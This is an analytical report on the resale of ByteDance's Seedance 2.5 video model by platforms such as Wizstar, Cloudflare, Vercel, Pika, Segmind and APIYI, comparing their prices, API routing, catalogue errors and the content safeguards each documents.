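A press release is good evidence of what a company claimed and when, but much weaker evidence that the claim is true, however many news sites carry it. The Indonesian site Tirto listed PR Newswire as the reporter, writer and editor of Wizstar's 5 August release, and added a disclaimer that Tirto had no part in preparing it. The website of the Claiborne Progress, a local American newspaper, carried AI Inspo's release with a notice that the company was "solely responsible for its accuracy".

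Wizstar's press release of 5 August shows that it expected to have the model soon, but not that ByteDance had promised it early access. ByteDance had already announced that the API was coming, so any seller following the news could have made the same prediction. Wizstar announced the launch at 10:59 a.m. New York time, about nine hours after the API was expected to open. That timing may reflect office hours more than when the model went live.

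AI Inspo's release is better evidence that the platform offered Seedance 2.5 on 13 August than that it did so on 7 August, because the release linked to the platform's Seedance 2.5 page, where a reader on the 13th could have checked for the model. The six-day delay isn't suspicious in itself, since a small company might well add a model before publicizing it.

Neither launch release quotes ByteDance or identifies it as the developer of Seedance 2.5. Neither seller claims a partnership with ByteDance or says whether it buys from BytePlus or a reseller. These omissions don't suggest that the sellers lacked permission, because ByteDance had opened the API to businesses and an ordinary customer has no particular reason to quote its supplier. But the releases aren't evidence that ByteDance chose these companies or gave them a discount. Pika's promotion with BytePlus is much better evidence of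 that kind of relationship.

### What Wizstar's $0.99 buys

Wizstar wrote in its launch release that users could unlock Seedance 2.5 by paying $0.99 or by taking out any membership, "which also includes 30 seconds of complimentary video generation credits". This most naturally means that only members get the 30 seconds, and that $0.99 buys only access to the model.

Two days earlier, Wizstar had said users could pay $0.99 or subscribe "and receive a minimum of 30-seconds of video generation credits as a bonus", which seems to offer the bonus to both groups. Wizstar may have made the offer less generous before launch or described the same offer in two ways.

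The difference matters because Wizstar pays for every second its customers generate. At BytePlus's list price, 30 seconds of Seedance 2.5 cost about $3.08 at 480p and $6.93 at 720p. The table shows what Wizstar would have left, before payment fees, if a customer used the whole bonus. The membership price of $8.99 a month is for the cheapest plan listed in GetApp's *Wizstar* (2026), a software directory entry from September.

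| What the customer gets | Customer pays | Left after 30 seconds at 480p | Left after 30 seconds at 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access only, for $0.99 | $0.99 | $0.99 (no bonus to pay for) | $0.99 (no bonus to pay for) |
| Access and 30 seconds, for $0.99 | $0.99 | −$2.09 | −$5.94 |
| First month's membership and 30 seconds | $8.99 | $5.91 | $2.06 |

If the $0.99 buys access only, Wizstar risks nothing. It collects a small payment, and the customer then needs credits to make a video.

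If the $0.99 also buys 30 seconds, Wizstar loses money on customers who use more than about 10 seconds at 480p, or about four at 720p. If every buyer used the full bonus and one in ten went on to subscribe, each new subscriber would cost Wizstar about $21 at 480p or $59 at 720p. The 720p figure is more than six months of fees at $8.99 a month, and Wizstar would also have to pay for the videos the subscriber made during that time. A company might accept that for a few weeks to attract business customers, but it would be a lot to spend on subscribers to the cheapest plan.

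The real cost could be lower. Wizstar promised "video generation credits" without tying them to Seedance 2.5 or to a resolution, so customers might have been able to spend them on a cheaper model. Wizstar may also have negotiated a discount, though there is no evidence of one.

Even on a generous reading of Wizstar's promotion, Dreamina's introductory month for $0.29 was a better deal. ByteDance pays only the cost of running its model for Dreamina's customers, while Wizstar has to pay ByteDance's price. At the list price, ByteDance would receive up to $6.93 from Wizstar for each person who tried the model through the promotion.

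### What members can make with their credits

The cheapest membership also comes with 1,310 credits a month, which GetApp equates to "up to 32 videos". The two larger plans cost $36.27 for 2,690 credits and $166.32 for 13,040. The advertised video counts for all three plans work out to 40 credits per video, or about $0.27 on the cheapest plan and a little over $0.50 on the others. Credits rarely cost half as much on the smallest plan as on larger ones, so $8.99 may be an introductory price.

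Those 32 videos are probably not Seedance 2.5 clips. Even at 480p, a five-second clip costs $0.51 at the list price, so 32 of them would cost Wizstar about $16, nearly twice what the member pays. Either the count assumes a cheaper model, or Wizstar expects most members to leave many of their credits unused. Neither GetApp nor Wizstar's releases give the number of credits Seedance 2.5 uses per second, which a member who wants to use it needs to know.

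Avatar videos appear to use far fewer credits. A Product Hunt commenter calculated that they use roughly one credit a second, so the cheapest plan would cover about 22 minutes a month. If that is right, Wizstar could afford to lose a little money on Seedance 2.5 to bring in customers who then stayed for the avatars, though it hasn't said this was the plan.

### How the free model compared

The free model, H3, supports a higher resolution than the paid Seedance 2.5 did at launch. H3 generates up to 15 seconds of video with stereo sound at up to 2K, according to a copy of MiniMax's model card on Hugging Face. A 2K frame is usually at least 2,000 pixels wide, compared with 1,280 for Seedance 2.5's launch maximum of 720p. Wizstar's customers were therefore paying mainly for longer videos and ByteDance's editing tools, and someone who needed a sharp 10-second advertisement may have had no reason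 to pay. Wizstar didn't specify whether free users could generate at the full 2K.

Wizstar hasn't explained how it could afford to give H3 away. MiniMax may have subsidised the offer. It may also have published the model's weights, since its model card includes a licence and links to two model-sharing sites. If so, Wizstar could run H3 on rented computers and pay for those instead of paying MiniMax's API price for each clip.

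All three memberships listed by GetApp let customers skip the queue, so free users with "unlimited" access could presumably make only as many clips as they were willing to wait for. By September, GetApp was listing H3 among the models included in the $8.99 plan. The free offer may have ended by then, or GetApp may have been listing every model available to subscribers, including free ones.

### What AI Inspo offers and what it leaves out

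AI Inspo described its service as "cost-effective" but published no prices in its announcement. It also didn't say how many free credits new users would get or how much video the credits would buy.

AI Inspo was more specific about functions, and these can be compared with the ones that Cloudflare lists for the API.

| Function | In the API | In AI Inspo's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Video from text | Yes | Yes |
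| Video from an image | Yes, including set first and last frames | Yes; first and last frames not mentioned |
| Reference inputs | 30 images, 10 videos, 10 audio clips | Images, video and audio; no numbers |
| Length | Chosen by the user or by the model | Adjustable |
| Frame shape | Can adapt automatically | Adjustable |
| Editing an existing video | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Extending a video | Yes | Not mentioned |

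AI Inspo may have offered editing and extension without advertising them. But both are among the model's main selling points, and Wizstar advertised editing part of the frame, so buyers had reason to check before paying. AI Inspo also advertised a camera movement control, which doesn't appear in Cloudflare's list. The simplest way to provide that control would be to add a phrase such as "slow pan to the left" to the user's prompt.

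Two platforms can sell the same model and give customers noticeably different results, because a seller with access to a function may still fail to make it work well. Beeble, another AI video site, announced separate tabs for creating, editing and extending videos with Seedance 2.5 in its update *MiniMax H3, Seedance 2.5 Edit & Extend, and more* (2026). Beeble said that edit requests had sometimes failed before the change. One possible cause is that an edit needs different settings from a new clip, such as the automatic length that Lee described.

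### What a shared menu means for ByteDance

ByteDance reaches customers quickly through platforms like Wizstar and AI Inspo because they already had websites, users and payment systems. It earns money on each clip without having to advertise to the person who makes it.

The customer's account is with the platform. GetApp describes a single pool of Wizstar credits that covers more than ten models, so a member disappointed by Seedance 2.5 can try the same prompt on H3 or Kling 3.0 without opening another account or buying anything new. The platform also decides which model newcomers see first and how much it costs. Wizstar's launch offer gave users a reason to start with MiniMax's model and pay for ByteDance's only if they needed more than 15 seconds or a better result.

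Much of this competition is between Chinese companies. AI Inspo lists Seedance 2.5 with H3, Kling 3.0 and Google's Veo 3, and only Veo 3 is American. The three video models GetApp names for Wizstar are all Chinese. H3 spread almost as fast as Seedance 2.5, at least among these sellers. Wizstar launched the two together on 7 August, Beeble had both by 13 August, and DomoAI launched both on 19 August.

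Some customers have good reasons to stay with Seedance 2.5. H3 can't make an unbroken 30-second shot, and someone halfway through an animated series may not want to risk a change in how the characters look. DomoAI marketed Seedance 2.5 to these customers, advertising the use of up to 30 images to keep a character the same from scene to scene. But it also offered H3 in the same reference tool, so trying the rival model on the next scene may take little more than choosing it from the menu.

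## Cloudflare: a ByteDance model in an American company's developer catalogue

Cloudflare also sells Seedance 2.5 alongside rival models, but its customers are developers who call the model from their own software. They pay from a prepaid Cloudflare balance and don't need an account with ByteDance. Cloudflare passes each request on and bills for it, but doesn't run the model on its own machines. Its page for the model was up by 13 August and gives no price, but Cloudflare's general terms imply ByteDance's list price plus a 5% fee.

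### What "on Workers AI" means

Cloudflare has two AI services. Workers AI runs models on processors that Cloudflare manages, while AI Gateway forwards requests to models that other companies run (Chen and Lu, *Unifying Workers AI and AI Gateway into a single AI control plane*, Cloudflare blog).

Seedance 2.5 comes through AI Gateway, so describing it as running "on Workers AI" would be misleading. The two are easy to confuse because developers use the same command, env.AI.run, for Cloudflare's own hosted models and for third-party ones, and find both in the same catalogue. On 26 July that catalogue, Cloudflare's *Models*, listed 204 models and labelled them "Cloudflare-hosted" or "Third-party". Workers AI also has its own shorter list, *Workers AI Models*, which in late May contained 78 models and referred readers to the larger catalogue for outside providers.

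Cloudflare labels Seedance 2.5 "Third-party". The model's identifier, bytedance/seedance-2.5, also indicates that it is an outside model, since Cloudflare starts the identifiers of models it hosts with "@cf/" and those of outside models with the maker's name. On 2 June, Cloudflare's page for the previous version, *Seedance 2.0*, used the clearer label "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare relays requests to the model.

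The difference matters most during an outage. In an April announcement, Cloudflare (2026) promised to reroute requests automatically when a model's provider goes down, as long as another provider offers the same model. Rerouting can't help with Seedance 2.5, because all requests for the model end up at ByteDance.

Cloudflare also advertises its data centres in 330 cities, which shorten the distance a request travels. This can save a chatbot user a noticeable fraction of a second but makes little difference to a video that takes about five minutes to generate.

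### One request, step by step

Cloudflare's simplest example is a request for a five-second, 720p clip of a golden retriever running through a field of sunflowers. A program hosted on Workers, Cloudflare's service for running customers' code, calls env.AI.run with the model's name, the prompt, the length and the resolution. A program hosted elsewhere can send the same details over the web. According to *REST API*, Cloudflare's guide to this second method, the developer identifies the account with a Cloudflare token and needs no key from the model's maker.

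The request goes first to the account's gateway, which Cloudflare creates if the developer hasn't set one up. The gateway can log the request and enforce a spending limit. Cloudflare then adds its own credentials for the provider and forwards the request. Cloudflare's *Workers Bindings* documents these steps for third-party models in general.

The sample reply on Cloudflare's Seedance 2.5 page is consistent with that account. Its keySource field has the value "Unified". According to Cloudflare's *Unified Billing*, the gateway looks for a provider key in the request, then for one stored in the account, and uses Cloudflare's own credentials only if it finds neither. "Unified" therefore most likely means that Cloudflare's credentials were used to pay for the clip.

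Cloudflare doesn't name the ByteDance platform that receives the request, but it is probably BytePlus ModelArk. Two sample pictures on Cloudflare's page are stored on a BytePlus server whose name includes "ark-doc", so whoever wrote the example probably took them from BytePlus's documentation. That suggests Cloudflare built its connection from BytePlus's instructions, though their location doesn't prove where customers' requests go.

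There is better evidence that Cloudflare deals with ByteDance directly. In April Cloudflare named ByteDance among the companies "who will provide their models through AI Gateway". Seedance 2.5 could instead reach Cloudflare through Replicate, a company that offers access to many models, though nothing indicates that it does. Cloudflare had absorbed Replicate's team and was moving Replicate's models onto AI Gateway.

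Cloudflare's sample code makes one call and waits for a reply containing the state "Completed" and the video's address. Cloudflare's own software presumably keeps checking whether the video is ready, so the developer's code doesn't have to. The page gives no limit on how long a call can stay open.

The video URL in the sample response points to a Cloudflare server for examples. Customers' videos might be stored there too, or Cloudflare might pass on a link to ByteDance's storage. Cloudflare doesn't say how long the link lasts, so developers would be wise to save the file straight away.

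Cloudflare then deducts the cost from the customer's credits. ByteDance presumably charges Cloudflare for the clip, although the terms between the two companies aren't public. In September, Cloudflare added a setting that stops requests from falling back on Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026) calls the per-request version "cf-aig-no-wholesale", and the word "wholesale" suggests that Cloudflare sees itself as a reseller.

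| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The program calls env.AI.run | Documented for Seedance 2.5 |
| The request passes through the account's gateway | Documented for all third-party models |
| Cloudflare adds its own credentials | Documented for all third-party models; the "Unified" field fits |
| BytePlus ModelArk receives the request | Inferred |
| Cloudflare checks until the video is ready | Inferred from the sample code |
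| The program receives a video address | Documented for Seedance 2.5 |
| Cloudflare deducts credits from the customer's balance | Documented for all third-party models |
| ByteDance charges Cloudflare | Inferred |

If ByteDance rejected Cloudflare's credentials, every customer who relies on them would lose access at the same time. Since 6 October, the error for this case has been 503, the web's standard code for an unavailable service. Customers couldn't fix the problem by changing their own settings.

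### What Cloudflare charges

Cloudflare lists no price on its Seedance 2.5 page, so someone without an account can't easily find it. In late August, Cloudflare's *Seedance 2.0* page still directed readers to the customer dashboard for pricing. Vercel, which runs a similar gateway, publishes its rate.

Under its public general terms, Cloudflare adds 5% when a customer buys credits, so $100 of credits costs $105. It then charges the provider's prices against those credits "with no markup". Cloudflare's *Pricing* listed the same terms in mid-November and added that customers can buy credits only with a credit card.

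If Cloudflare pays BytePlus's list price and passes it on unchanged, a customer's costs would be:

| Request | BytePlus list price | With Cloudflare's 5% fee |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds at 480p | $0.51 | $0.54 |
| 5 seconds at 720p | $1.16 | $1.21 |
| 30 seconds at 480p | $3.08 | $3.24 |
| 30 seconds at 720p | $6.93 | $7.28 |
| Edit of a 30-second clip at 720p | $8.29 | $8.71 |

A customer who paid $105 could therefore make 14 full-length clips at 720p and have about $3 of credit left. The fee brings the total to about what Segmind charges. Because Cloudflare collects the fee when it sells the credits, customers also pay it on credits they never use.

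These figures depend on a general promise, and Cloudflare's billing page doesn't mention ByteDance. A developer can test the promise by generating a five-second clip at 720p and checking that the cost in the gateway's log is about $1.16. The monthly invoice is less useful because, since 1 September, Cloudflare has shown only a total for each model, without the number of tokens or the price per token.

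For the extra 5%, the customer gets a single bill for models from many companies, plus AI Gateway's records and controls. Spending limits are more valuable for video than for most text models, because a faulty program that orders 100 long clips could cost about $700. Cloudflare introduced these limits in June for models whose prices it knows. It had also introduced automatic retries, which repeat a failed request up to five times. Retries should cost little with Seedance 2.5 if Cloudflare, like BytePlus, charges only for successful videos.

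A developer may be able to avoid the fee by supplying a BytePlus key. Under Cloudflare's general rules, such keys take priority over its own credentials, but the Seedance 2.5 page gives no example. A developer who already has a BytePlus account could also call ByteDance directly.

### Was the 7 August merger connected with Seedance?

Cloudflare combined billing for Workers AI and AI Gateway on 7 August, apparently by coincidence the same day ByteDance opened the Seedance 2.5 API.

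Cloudflare had started joining the two services months earlier. On 16 April, it made outside models available through env.AI.run, which had previously served models on Workers AI. It advertised more than 70 models from over 12 providers, including ByteDance. BytePlus opened Seedance 2.0 to customers outside China that same month. At first, only programs running on Workers could use Cloudflare's combined service. On 21 May, Cloudflare extended it to software running anywhere, and by 2 June it was offering Seedance 2.0.

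The main change on 7 August was that Cloudflare let customers spend AI Gateway credits on Workers AI, the models it hosts itself. Until then, according to Chen and Lu, customers could spend the credits only on outside providers. Cloudflare also raised the limit on requests to some large hosted models from 20 to 50 a minute for customers who paid with credits. Cloudflare did not need either change to sell Seedance 2.5, because credits already worked for ByteDance's models.

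Chen and Lu don't mention ByteDance or video. Their examples use GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 Code, two Chinese models that generate text and code. A planned joint launch is also unlikely because ByteDance's reported dates for the API had already slipped by several weeks. Cloudflare could have learned the final date a few days ahead, as Wizstar apparently did, but it had no obvious reason to time a billing change around one video model.

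Cloudflare probably added Seedance 2.5 between 7 and 13 August. Its catalogue of 26 July, which listed the newest models first, showed Seedance 2.0 and its fast version among the recent additions, but not 2.5. An archived copy of the Seedance 2.5 page shows that the page was online by 13 August. The API opened on 7 August, so Cloudflare probably didn't add the model before then. It may have offered the model that day, but there is no direct evidence of that.

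Cloudflare's changelog for AI Gateway doesn't record the model's arrival. This is weak evidence about the launch's date or importance, because the changelog mostly covers changes to the service. Cloudflare did use the changelog to advertise a half-price offer on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 August.

Adding the new version can't have taken much work, since Cloudflare already had a ByteDance connection and a way to charge for it. Cloudflare also reused three example prompts from the old page: the dog in the sunflowers, a drone shot of misty mountains, and drops of ink spreading through water.

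### What developers lost and gained

Developers who moved from Seedance 2.0 to 2.5 on Cloudflare could use many more references but lost the highest resolution. The table compares the settings on Cloudflare's pages for Seedance 2.0 on 2 June and Seedance 2.5 on 21 September.

| Setting | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 480p, 720p or 1080p | 480p or 720p |
| Length | 4 to 12 seconds | Set by the user or chosen automatically |
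| Reference images | Up to 4 | Up to 30 |
| Reference videos | 1 | Up to 10 |
| Reference audio | No setting | Up to 10 clips |
| Default frame shape | Widescreen | Matches the reference where possible |
| File format | No choice | MP4 or MOV |

By 21 September other sellers already offered 1080p, so ByteDance was no longer imposing the 720p maximum. Cloudflare's customers could still use Seedance 2.0 for 1080p videos of up to 12 seconds, but in June Cloudflare didn't allow reference images at that resolution.

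Cloudflare had also offered a more limited version of Seedance 2.0, with clips of up to 12 seconds instead of the model's 15. Its description advertised up to nine reference images, three videos and three audio files, but the settings below it accepted only four images and one video. Buyers of Seedance 2.5 therefore have reason to check the settings as well as the description.

Some settings for Seedance 2.5 have limited or no effect. Cloudflare lists an option for a fixed camera but warns that ByteDance doesn't currently support it, so developers have to request a fixed camera in the prompt. The model also accepts a seed, a number that normally lets a developer repeat a result, but the same seed isn't guaranteed to produce the same video. If the developer supplies a first or last frame, Cloudflare ignores the chosen aspect ratio and fits the video to the image. The only frame rate allowed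 is 24 frames a second.

Cloudflare's zero data retention option may also have no effect on Seedance 2.5. It is meant to send requests only to provider services that don't keep prompts or results. In the July catalogue, Google's Veo 3.1 and several MiniMax models had the "Zero data retention" label, but none of the ByteDance models did. When a provider doesn't support the option, Cloudflare sends the request anyway under the normal arrangements, so turning it on doesn't by itself stop ByteDance from keeping the prompt or the video.

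## Vercel, Pika, Segmind and APIYI: what sellers with public prices add

Customers have to work out the price of Seedance 2.5 on Cloudflare from the company's general terms. Four other sellers publish a rate per million video tokens, which can be compared directly with BytePlus's list price of $10.70. Vercel charges the same, Pika charges $11.235 (5% more), and Segmind charges about $11.26 (5.3% more). APIYI was the most expensive of the four, at $12.60 by 31 August, about 18% above the list price.

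The table applies ByteDance's token formula to 720p widescreen video without reference videos. Actual bills are about a cent higher because of the extra frame.

| Seller | Rate per million tokens | 5 seconds | 30 seconds | Added to a 30-second clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BytePlus (list price) | $10.70 | $1.16 | $6.93 | – |
| Vercel | $10.70 | $1.16 | $6.93 | $0.00 |
| Pika | $11.235 | $1.21 | $7.28 | $0.35 |
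| Segmind | $11.263 | $1.22 | $7.30 | $0.36 |
| APIYI, from 31 August | $12.60 | $1.36 | $8.16 | $1.23 |

A studio making 1,000 five-second clips a month would pay about $58 more at Pika than at Vercel, and $205 more at APIYI.

Pika and Segmind charge almost the same price but calculate it differently. Pika adds 5% to the list price, while Segmind divides the list price by 0.95, so Segmind keeps 5% of what the customer pays.

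A markup of around 5% seems common. AIsa, another reseller, has the same $11.235 rate as Pika, and Cloudflare adds 5% when it sells credits. Competition may explain this, since a developer who cares only about price can go to Vercel.

### How Vercel can gain by adding nothing

Vercel promises "no markup and no platform fee on tokens" in its *AI Gateway Pricing*. Customers buy credits in advance and cover any payment processing fees, so some will pay slightly more than $10.70. Enterprise customers can avoid those fees by paying by invoice.

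Vercel charges for optional extras, but most add very little to the cost of a video. For example, restricting a whole team to approved providers costs $0.10 per 1,000 requests, while 1,000 five-second clips at 720p cost $1,156. The exception is Regional Hosting, which lets a customer choose whether Vercel receives its requests in the EU or the United States. It adds 5% to the cost of each video, which brings Vercel's price up to Pika's.

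The larger benefit is probably to the rest of Vercel's business. *AI Gateway Market Splits Into Three*, a note by Sacra, which researches private companies, describes the gateway as an addition to the platform where Vercel's customers already build their apps. Seedance 2.5 gives those customers one less reason to open an account elsewhere. It can also lead them to other Vercel products. For example, the model accepts reference pictures only as web links, so Vercel tells developers to upload local files first to Vercel Blob, its storage service.

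Vercel may also pay less for the model than its customers do. It offers volume discounts on token spending, which would be easier to afford if its suppliers gave it discounts too. There is no public evidence that ByteDance gives Vercel a discount.

New users may be able to try Seedance 2.5 for free on Vercel, which gives accounts that have never made a payment $5 of credit every 30 days. That would cover about 21 seconds of video at 720p, but the credit works only with some models, and Seedance 2.5 may not be one of them.

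### Pika's 5% and its discount with BytePlus

Pika makes its own video models and also sells other companies' models to developers. The 5% markup also applies to Seedance 2.0, since dividing Pika's prices for that model by 1.05 gives round numbers: $7.00 at 720p without video input, $4.30 at 720p with it, and $4.00 at 4K.

The $7.00 figure matches OpenRouter's price for Seedance 2.0, and Pika's list shows that it applies to requests without video input. BytePlus therefore almost certainly raised its 720p rate by 53% outside China.

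Until 16 September, Pika sold Seedance 2.5 at 1080p for $9.36 per million tokens instead of $12.285. It advertised this as 24% off, in a promotion "run in partnership with BytePlus". A 30-second clip cost $13.65 instead of $17.91.

Pika's discounted rate is exactly 20% below the $11.70 BytePlus appears to charge. Its discounted rate for requests with video input, $5.60, is also exactly 20% below the $7.00 BytePlus rate inferred from Segmind's prices. The simplest explanation is that BytePlus cut its price by 20% and Pika dropped its markup during the offer. Pika would then have made nothing on those clips, but it could advertise a price below BytePlus's own. Alternatively, Pika may have paid for part of the discount itself.

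Pika has since added 4K at $5.17 per million tokens. That is less than half its 720p rate, but each 4K frame uses nine times as many tokens, so a second costs about $1.01 and a 30-second clip costs $30.15. Pika warns customers that a lower token rate doesn't mean a lower price. The 4K clip still costs less than half the $62 estimate based on BytePlus's 720p rate.

Customers can also order a 480p draft, at $0.54 for five seconds, and have Pika produce a 1080p or 4K version of it within seven days. Pika charges for the final version as a separate job.

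### Did Pika have the model a week early?

Pika may have offered Seedance 2.5 from 31 July, a week before the API opened. The only evidence is a plan that DoNews reported on 30 July. Neither Pika's price list nor its specification for the model confirms the date.

An undated copy of Pika's API catalogue counts slightly against the claim. It lists 112 models, including Seedance 2.0 but not 2.5, and Pika recommends 2.0 as the default for video. It also lists a DeepSeek model whose identifier ends in 0731. If those digits are a date, the copy is from 31 July or later, when Pika's API still did not include Seedance 2.5.

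DoNews could still be right, because Pika also has its own app for creators and could have added the model there before selling it to developers. 第一财经's report of the 31 July launch doesn't confirm this or rule it out, since it mentions other platforms but names only Jimeng and Doubao.

凤凰网 reported that the biggest spenders would have had a head start of only 48 hours under the abandoned July schedule. A full week for Pika would have been much longer. Pika's exact start date is unclear, but it was selling the model before its discount ended on 16 September.

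### Segmind's rate went up after its own test

Segmind started with a smaller markup, charging $10.97 per million tokens, 2.5% above the list price. In a test on its blog, it generated five clips through its own API at that rate for a total of $14.81. Five seconds at 720p cost $1.1946 and 30 seconds cost $7.1184. Both charges match the token formula with one extra frame, so the results are credible even though Segmind was testing its own service.

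Segmind later raised the rate to $11.263 but updated only part of its pricing page. The cost estimator gives $1.227 for a five-second clip, which fits the new rate, while the tables below it give $1.19, which fits the old one. Those tables include 1080p, which Segmind added on 18 August, so the increase probably came after that date. A customer who budgets from the tables will be about 2.7% short. In Segmind's example of a team making 30 clips a day, the daily bill would be about $36.80 instead of $35.84.

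In return for its markup, Segmind offers developers a simpler connection. A developer's software sends one request and gets back the finished video and the exact charge, so it doesn't have to keep checking whether the job is done. In the blog test, a five-second clip at 720p took 107 seconds and a 30-second clip took 145, both well under the 300 seconds that Apiframe gives as typical. Segmind's pricing page now shows about 234 seconds, presumably an average, so the model may have slowed down as more people used it.

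### APIYI's three prices in three days

APIYI launched Seedance 2.5 on 28 August at $0.90 for five seconds of 720p video, almost the same as its price for Seedance 2.0. It raised the price by 50% on 30 August and changed it again on 31 August.

| Date | Apparent calculation at 720p | Rate per million tokens | 5 seconds at 720p | 30 seconds at 720p | 5 seconds at 1080p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 August | 46 × 0.18 | $8.28 | $0.90 | $5.37 | $2.25 |
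| 30 August | 46 × 0.27 | $12.42 | $1.35 | $8.06 | $3.37 |
| 31 August | 70 × 0.18 | $12.60 | $1.37 | $8.18 | $3.09 |

The second column is an inference, but it gives all three 720p prices to within a fraction of a cent. APIYI publishes the multipliers 0.18 and 0.27, and 46 and 70 are Volcano Engine's mainland prices in yuan for Seedance 2.0 and 2.5. APIYI therefore seems to have billed Seedance 2.5 at launch as if it were Seedance 2.0.

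That price was too low to last. It was about 23% below BytePlus's list price and, at April's exchange rate, about 19% below Volcano Engine's. Unless APIYI had a discount, it was losing more than a dollar on every 30-second clip.

APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 moves to its own SeeDance25 group* (2026) attributes the increase to Volcano Engine's higher rate for 2.5 and calls it "not an APIYI markup". The mainland prices reported by 凤凰网 support this explanation for the increase, but APIYI's final price of $12.60 is still about 23% above the mainland price at April's exchange rate.

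The 30 August change also required customers to enable a separate billing group for Seedance 2.5, or their requests would fail. A day later, APIYI's *Seedance 2.5 and the 2.0 family share the SeeDance2 group* (2026) announced a return to a single group. The new rate was the same at every resolution, so the price of 720p rose by about 1% and the price of 1080p fell by 8%. At 1080p, APIYI's markup over BytePlus's apparent rate is only about 8%.

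APIYI's launch tests also showed that customers can easily overspend on Seedance 2.5 if they don't specify a length. Seedance 2.0 defaults to five seconds, but Seedance 2.5 sets the length itself. In APIYI's test it set 10 seconds, which doubled the cost.

APIYI's customers request the model as doubao-seedance-2-5-260628, while BytePlus's name for it begins with "dreamina", according to CometAPI. Doubao is the name of ByteDance's assistant in China, so APIYI probably buys the model from Volcano Engine on the mainland. Its prices also suggest this, because it charges $12.60 without video input and $7.56 with it, exactly 0.18 times Volcano Engine's two rates in yuan.

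This doesn't prove who APIYI buys from. A reseller can choose its own name for a model and convert that name before passing on the request, and it can base its prices on Volcano Engine's without being a direct customer. It might also buy from another reseller. The name also doesn't show whether Volcano Engine allows its customers to resell the model abroad.

### When a catalogue page is wrong

Vercel advertises the model as "native 4K" and repeats the claim in the FAQ on the same page. But the settings stop at 1080p, so a developer who bought credits to make 4K video would have no way to request it.

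Vercel's launch notice doesn't mention 4K, so the sales text may have come from coverage of the June announcement. ByteDance released a 4K version in the autumn, but a customer still needs a seller that offers it, such as Pika.

The sample reply in Pika's specification for Seedance 2.5 contains a less obvious mistake. It shows a charge of $0.372189 for 50,638 tokens, or $7.35 per million, which is Pika's rate for Seedance 2.0. Pika apparently reused an example from the older model. At the Seedance 2.5 rate, the charge would be $0.57.

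### Higgsfield and the cost of buying by subscription

Creative platforms that sell credits usually charge much more than these four sellers. In the spring, Higgsfield sold Seedance 2.0 at 720p for $0.30 a second, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch. CnTechPost reported a price of about $0.14 a second in mainland China. BytePlus charged about $0.15 outside China.

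Higgsfield's markup is smaller on Seedance 2.5 than on 2.0. In October, an eight-second clip at 720p used 56 of the 1,000 monthly credits in Higgsfield's $49 plan. That works out to $2.74, or $0.34 a second, which is 48% above the list price. The Batch doesn't say which plan its $0.30 figure was based on, so the two markups may not be strictly comparable. But Higgsfield's 1080p prices on the $49 plan show the same pattern. An eight-second clip went from 96 credits with Seedance 2.0 to 128 with 2.5, an increase of a third, while BytePlus's 1080p rate appears to have risen by about half.

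Larger plans lower the price per clip further. Higgsfield's biggest Ultra plan costs $310 for 9,000 credits. If the customer uses all of them, the eight-second 720p clip costs about $1.93, 4% above the list price. Subscribers also get Higgsfield's camera controls and tools for reusing characters, which the list price doesn't include.

Higgsfield claims a closer relationship with ByteDance than most sellers do. In *Seedance 2.0 Pricing in 2026* (2026), Higgsfield said a partnership with ByteDance gave it exclusive access to a version called Seedance 2.0 Enhanced Fast. There is no sign that the partnership gives subscribers to its $49 plan a lower price for Seedance 2.5.

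Subscribers to ByteDance's own Dreamina pay about as much as Higgsfield's subscribers. After the introductory month, Dreamina's basic plan in the United States costs $15 for 1,575 credits, and a second of Seedance 2.5 at 720p uses 37 credits. That is $0.35 a second, about 50% more than ByteDance charges through its API. Dreamina still advertises itself as far cheaper than Higgsfield, comparing its introductory rate of $0.0068 a second with $0.047 for a Higgsfield offer. At regular monthly prices, a 30-second clip costs about $10.57 on Dreamina and $10.29 on Higgsfield's $49 plan, if Higgsfield's credits rise in proportion to length.

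## Copyright, faces and data: which protections reach users of other platforms

Sellers of Seedance 2.5 differ in their safeguards as well as their prices. On Dreamina, ByteDance promises to block copyrighted characters, act against the unauthorised use of people's likenesses and mark videos as AI-made. Cloudflare and Vercel sell the same model without Dreamina's app, and their pages mention few of these protections. The best-documented check outside ByteDance's own apps is a scan for real faces in uploaded pictures. There is much less evidence on whether other platforms block copyrighted characters, over which Hollywood studios threatened ByteDance with legal action in February 2026.

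### Where a check can run

A company can refuse a prompt or a reference file before the model generates a video, and it can inspect or mark the finished video. ByteDance can do all of this on its own servers. Every seller has to send its requests there, so one filter could cover all their customers. ByteDance could instead build the filter into Dreamina, but then requests from Vercel would bypass it. Or it could run the filter on its servers but make it stricter for some customers.

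Other protections work only in the app where people make the video. Dreamina can limit the model to subscribers above a certain age and give them a button for reporting a clip. ByteDance can't do either for someone using another company's website, so the company running the site has to.

In the spring, CapCut was refusing uploaded images that contained real faces or copyrighted characters. The Batch wrote at the time, in *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, that it was unclear whether ByteDance's safeguards extended to videos made through other companies' APIs.

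### What Dreamina promises

In its launch statement of 31 July, Dreamina promised to mark videos with a visible label identifying them as AI-generated and an invisible watermark that software can detect. It also promised to attach C2PA Content Credentials, an industry-standard signed record of a file's origin.

Dreamina also bans hate, nudity, non-consensual sexual content, harmful misinformation and the unauthorised use of a person's likeness. It enforces these rules by blocking prompts, moderating content and acting on users' reports. It promises to protect copyright by using blocking technology, doing its own monitoring and working directly with rightsholders. It mentions "extensive stress-testing" but gives no results.

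Almost none of this is specific to Seedance 2.5. Dreamina made the same promises for an image model it launched that day, and described them as similar to the safeguards on its other products. But it offered Seedance 2.5 only to subscribers over 16, and stated no minimum age for the image model. Dreamina also didn't say whether it would refuse every uploaded picture of a real face, as CapCut did with Seedance 2.0, or only those used without permission.

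### What API sellers document

Cloudflare says "face or deepfake detection" can block reference images in Seedance 2.5. It mentions this when describing a setting for AI-made characters, which sends their pictures through ByteDance's library of virtual avatars. Without the setting, a face filter might block legitimate work, because a lifelike invented character can look like a photograph of a real person. ByteDance runs the library, so it presumably decides which pictures qualify.

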